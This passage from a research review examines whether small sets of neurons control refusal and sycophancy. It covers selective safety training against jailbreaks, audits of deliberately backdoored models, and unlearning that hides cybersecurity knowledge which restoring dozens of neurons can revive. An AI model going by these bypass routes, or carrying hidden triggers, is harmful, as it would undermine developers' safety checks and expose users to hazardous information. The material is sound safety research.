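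However, the sparsity result concerns one token at a time. The strongest 7.8% of neurons can be a different set on every token, so the result doesn't show that a behaviour has a short, fixed list of neurons, and it is compatible with the low reuse that Li and Subramani found. A small rise in average loss can also hide serious damage, as it did when Ji and colleagues removed Qwen3-8B's keystone neurons, though Tigges and colleagues report modest effects on their model's capabilities.

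#### Replies to three objections

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) considered three reasons why researchers had abandoned neurons. Their work, done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons output as well as what activates them.

- **Neurons fire on unrelated inputs.** Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These have little in common, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases.
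- **Representations change between layers.** When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.
- **Facts are spread over many neurons.** They agree that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still read how the model recalls it.

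The "John" neuron shows that such neurons can be understood, but it is still a problem for specificity, because removing it for its role in one fact could also affect the other. The most important point for a short list is the concession in the third reply that readable neurons can still be too numerous for a few of them to control the answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use safety tasks to test whether readable neurons are useful in practice.

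#### How the numbers change with model size

Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

| Dense model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
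|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A dense model uses all its neurons on every token, but in all four families the share needed falls as models grow. In Gemma 3 it drops from 37.9% to 21.5%. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, however, so the number needed still rises steeply. The falling share fits Goodfire's argument, while the rising number supports the other side, because a researcher who wants to explain everything a large model does on one token has far more neurons to explain.

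Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse if the count includes its "shared expert", which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. It needs 12% if all the active neurons are ranked together.

The router may also make neurons look more selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead of the router. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from grouping the tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model.

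The rising counts also have weaknesses. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows them a smaller absolute increase (0.058 for a loss of 2.0, compared with 0.087 for a loss of 3.0). The study also ranks neurons by the strength of their activations, which is a poor guide to their effect on the output, so a better score might lower the counts. Most importantly here, the counts cover everything a model does on a token, so a model that needs 286,000 neurons to predict ordinary text could still rely on a few hundred for refusal.

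#### Superposition in the residual stream

Part of the disagreement may come from treating MLP neurons and the residual stream as the same case. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream needs much more compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons have to pass information through its 4,096 coordinates. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit.

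If this is right, refusal could be a direction in the residual stream and still depend on identifiable neurons that write to that direction or read from it. The success of direction-based methods would then not be a reason to avoid studying neurons. Linsefors supports the idea with theoretical reasons and some indirect evidence, but it still needs to be tested on specific behaviours.

#### What text the researchers tested

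Other critics doubt how much Goodfire's results explain. The news report on Cammarata's essay quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a more specific objection: the value of an explanation lies in predicting what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so it matters which texts the researchers used. The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on nonsense, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, on system prompts and on jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are especially relevant to refusal. A neuron might detect harmful requests reliably in ordinary text and stay quiet when someone hides the same request in a story,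 so a description that is accurate on web pages could fail on the prompts for which developers most need it.

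## Training or editing only the selected neurons

If a set of neurons produces a behaviour, training only those neurons should change the behaviour without affecting the model's other abilities. Several groups have used this idea to make models refuse harmful requests or agree less with users' mistakes. Their results are only weak evidence of whether they found the right neurons, because training can build a behaviour in neurons that were not previously involved in it.

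### How selective training works

Ordinary fine-tuning moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the training loss $L$. Selective training multiplies each step by a mask:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, m\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $m$ is 1 for the weights of selected neurons and 0 for all others. The whole model still runs, and gradients still pass through the frozen weights to reach the selected ones. (Masking the gradient doesn't completely freeze a weight if the optimiser uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.)

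A candidate set of 459 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B has 5.6 million weights, about 0.07% of the model. The usual alternative for training few parameters is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. At rank 1, LoRA trains only 18,432 parameters for a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix, but it can change all 58.7 million entries. The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor measure of how much of the model changes.

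### Training neurons to refuse

In their 2025 study of safety neurons, Zhao and colleagues also trained only the rows and columns they had selected, a method they call SN-Tune. They used 50 examples of refusals, each only once, and the training took two to four minutes.

The table shows the average success rate of four kinds of attack, one of which is simply asking, and the average accuracy on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics. Two of the paper's averages don't match its individual scores, so the table gives corrected values.

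| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5% | 3.0% | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.5% | 2.0% | 67.4% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70.8% | 4.5% | 58.3% | 59.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, base | 98.8% | 5.3% | 29.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 100% | 13.5% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 100% | 13.8% | 64.5% | 65.4% |

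The small gains in accuracy are probably not real improvements. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 6.4 points in mathematics after training on 50 refusals, but the paper gives two scores for the unedited model on the same test, 63.2% and 75.9%. Differences in how the test was run can evidently change the score more than the training did. The results also don't cover harmless requests that sound dangerous, which the trained models might refuse too.

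Zhao and colleagues compared SN-Tune with circuit breakers, a method that trains LoRA adapters to disrupt the model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful text. After circuit-breaker training, attacks succeeded 3.0–10.0% of the time on the three instruction-tuned models and 87.5–92.5% of the time on the base models.

Successfully training selected neurons to produce a behaviour is weak evidence that they produced it before training. The base models complied with nearly every harmful request, so none of their neurons can have been producing many refusals. Yet SN-Tune took only minutes to teach them to refuse by training the selected rows and columns.

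Further training on other tasks can weaken refusal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happens when safety neurons are also "foundation neurons", which the model needs for general tasks, so they tried training only the safety neurons that are not foundation neurons. After later training on school mathematics, the attack success rate was 26.0% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, down from 41.0%, and 41.0% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, down from 79.0%. Choosing neurons this way seems to preserve more of the refusal behaviour, though much of it is still lost.

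### Sharing one update among many neurons

*NeST* selects neurons using classifiers that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then groups those that respond similarly across prompts. All the neurons in a group share one trained vector $u$, which is added to their input weights. For the gate part of a neuron,

$$x \cdot (g_j + u) = x \cdot g_j + x \cdot u$$

Each neuron in the group keeps its original response, $x \cdot g_j$, and gains a new signal, $x \cdot u$, which is the same for the whole group. In effect, training creates a new detector whose output reaches the rest of the model through existing neurons. On average, *NeST* trains 0.4 million parameters but changes about 5.3 million weights, because it adds each trained vector to several neurons.

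The training set had 20,000 examples. Half paired a direct harmful request with a refusal, and half paired a reasoning question with a helpful answer. The test used 1,000 jailbreaks, which the training set did not contain. The table gives averages for ten models, with results from two judge models.

| Method | Parameters trained | Attack success, Qwen3Guard | Attack success, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
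| None | – | 44.5% | 17.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| LoRA, lowest rank | 4.1 million | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| SN-Tune | 116 million | 50.4% | 11.2% |
| *NeST* | 0.4 million | 1.1% | 3.9% |

*NeST* comes close to full fine-tuning with either judge. Its advantage over LoRA is less certain because it shrinks from 6.5 percentage points to 0.5 when the judge changes, and because a higher rank might have helped LoRA.

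SN-Tune did far worse in the *NeST* study than in its original study, and by one judge's scores it made the models less safe. *NeST* tested different jailbreaks and omits SN-Tune from its table of training settings, so it is hard to tell whether the neuron selection or the training caused the difference.

Training with *NeST* also lowered average accuracy, from 60.9% to 57.2% on general knowledge, from 74.0% to 69.1% on science questions and from 61.2% to 60.3% on mathematics. The study doesn't report these scores for full fine-tuning or LoRA, so its results don't show whether training only the selected neurons lowers accuracy less. The trained models refused only 0.9% of 500 harmless prompts, but these were reasoning questions from the same collection as the harmless training examples, so they were an easier test than harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

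The list of neurons remained useful after other developers fine-tuned the models for medicine, finance, programming and other purposes. The fine-tuned models were more vulnerable than the originals, and attacks on them succeeded 53.8% of the time on average. Training new vectors for the neurons and groups found in the original models lowered that rate to 0.8%.

### Training against sycophancy

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) applied selective training to sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained a classifier to recognise sycophantic answers from sparse autoencoder features in several layers. They then converted the classifier's weights back into the coordinates of the MLP's input, selected about 3% of these coordinates and masked the gradients of the rest.

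The paper calls the selected units neurons, but they seem to be coordinates of the vectors that enter and leave the MLP block. Every hidden unit in a layer reads from and writes to these coordinates, so the training probably changed a few of each hidden unit's weights. The training therefore can't show whether a small group of hidden units controls sycophancy.

The table shows how often each model preferred the answer that matched the user's stated views.

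| Questions about | 2B, before | 2B, after | 9B, before | 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing research | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |

On politics, sycophancy rose by 29 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one, although O'Brien and colleagues write that it fell on all three tests. The scores near 50% are also ambiguous, because a model choosing between two answers could score 50% either by ignoring the user's opinion or by always picking the same letter. The study includes no tests of general ability that would help to tell these apart.

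They also selected coordinates with a second classifier, trained directly on the model's activations. Its weights differed strongly from those of the first classifier, yet training the coordinates it selected had a similar effect. In the 2B model, the scores were 50.3% for language-processing research, 54.0% for philosophy and 86.4% for politics. This suggests that the exact choice of coordinates may not matter much.

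### Would random neurons do as well?

A direct way to test whether the selected neurons are better to train than others is to train a layer-matched random control on the same data for the same number of steps. *NeST* and *A Few Bad Neurons* don't include this control, and Zhao and colleagues' main tuning results compare SN-Tune only with circuit breakers. Without it, the studies show that training a small set of parameters is enough to learn the behaviour, which is useful when compute is limited, but not that the selected neurons were better than others or that they produced the behaviour before training.

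The other comparisons in *NeST* don't settle this either. Attack success was 3.7% with its strictest threshold for selecting neurons, 1.1% with the default and 0.5% with the loosest. The looser thresholds may have helped by adding neurons that matter for safety, or just by adding more weights to train.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked for the best possible edit at a given location instead of testing a single fixed edit. In their example, the best edits at random locations could be as effective as training the full model. They conclude that a localised edit's success is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

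Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already found a related problem in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a factual prompt and then restores the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the right answer, that layer appears to carry the fact. They then edited the MLP weights at different layers to make the model give a new answer.

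The causal tracing results did not help predict which layer would be best to edit. Making the editing task more like causal tracing did produce a relationship, but the choice of layer still predicted editing success far better than the tracing results did.

One possible explanation is that a fact passes through several layers on its way to the output, so a strong edit at any of them can override it. If so, the tracing results could correctly describe how the model normally recalls the fact and still be a poor guide to editing. Whether an edit works also wouldn't establish whether the fact is located at the edited layer.

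Later work suggests that location matters more for how well an edit lasts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) trained models to forget or replace facts by changing only certain components. When they trained the components that look up a fact, rather than components chosen by other methods, the edits held up better against reworded questions and attempts to retrain the fact. A study of refusal neurons could therefore repeat its comparison of selected and random neurons after unrelated fine-tuning, since the two might look equally good at first.

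### Neurons as ready-made tools

The method in Shone and Dunlap's second post uses no training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them and the words that their output vectors promote, so the method needed no labelled examples.

These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier can combine weak signals from many neurons, which may explain its advantage. Steering a model's behaviour with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. This shows that the vectors point in useful directions, but not how much the neurons themselves contribute to the behaviour when nobody intervenes.

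### Finding what fine-tuning changed

Neurons are especially convenient for comparing a fine-tuned model with the original, because each neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. Some had backdoors, which make a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated text. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had.

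They also tested whether neurons help an auditor discover such behaviours. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, the auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which did not know what each model had learned. It examined 58 models with hidden behaviours three times with each of three sets of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
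|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and the effect of pushing the model further in the direction that fine-tuning had changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, and information about neurons | 75% |

Information about neurons added 14 percentage points to an already stronger method, less than half of the total gain. It helped with one model that would discuss Israeli food only in 2027. The behaviour never appeared in the outputs because none of the audit prompts mentioned that year. The auditor with neuron information still identified it all three times. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, using descriptions of how the researchers had trained each model.

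### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning methods train a model to forget hazardous information, and developers usually check them with multiple-choice questions. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it. As 新智元 reports, they compared the probabilities that 23 unlearned models gave to the full text of each answer, instead of asking the models for a letter. Fourteen of the 23 still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly, even though some unlearned models had scored close to chance on the multiple-choice test.

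Comparing neurons before and after unlearning showed that the unlearning methods hid answers in two ways. Some methods worked like a backdoor, in which cybersecurity text triggered a disruption of the model's computation. With others, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers, and the model suppressed it near the output. Some of these methods had greatly increased the activations of neurons that were already active on almost any text. In a few models, restoring several dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the correct answers rank first again.

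Removing even one fact seems to need more extensive changes. 新智元 reports that for 15 of the 18 facts tested, erasing the fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. After an intervention on neurons that help recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez, having lost the answer but kept related knowledge about Latin American writers.

Studies that look only at a model's behaviour also find that unlearned information can return. 新智元 describes a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger in which fine-tuning a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten restored 88% of its earlier accuracy on other forgotten facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that models can pass standard tests of forgetting but reveal the information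 when researchers change the questions or use strategic prompts.
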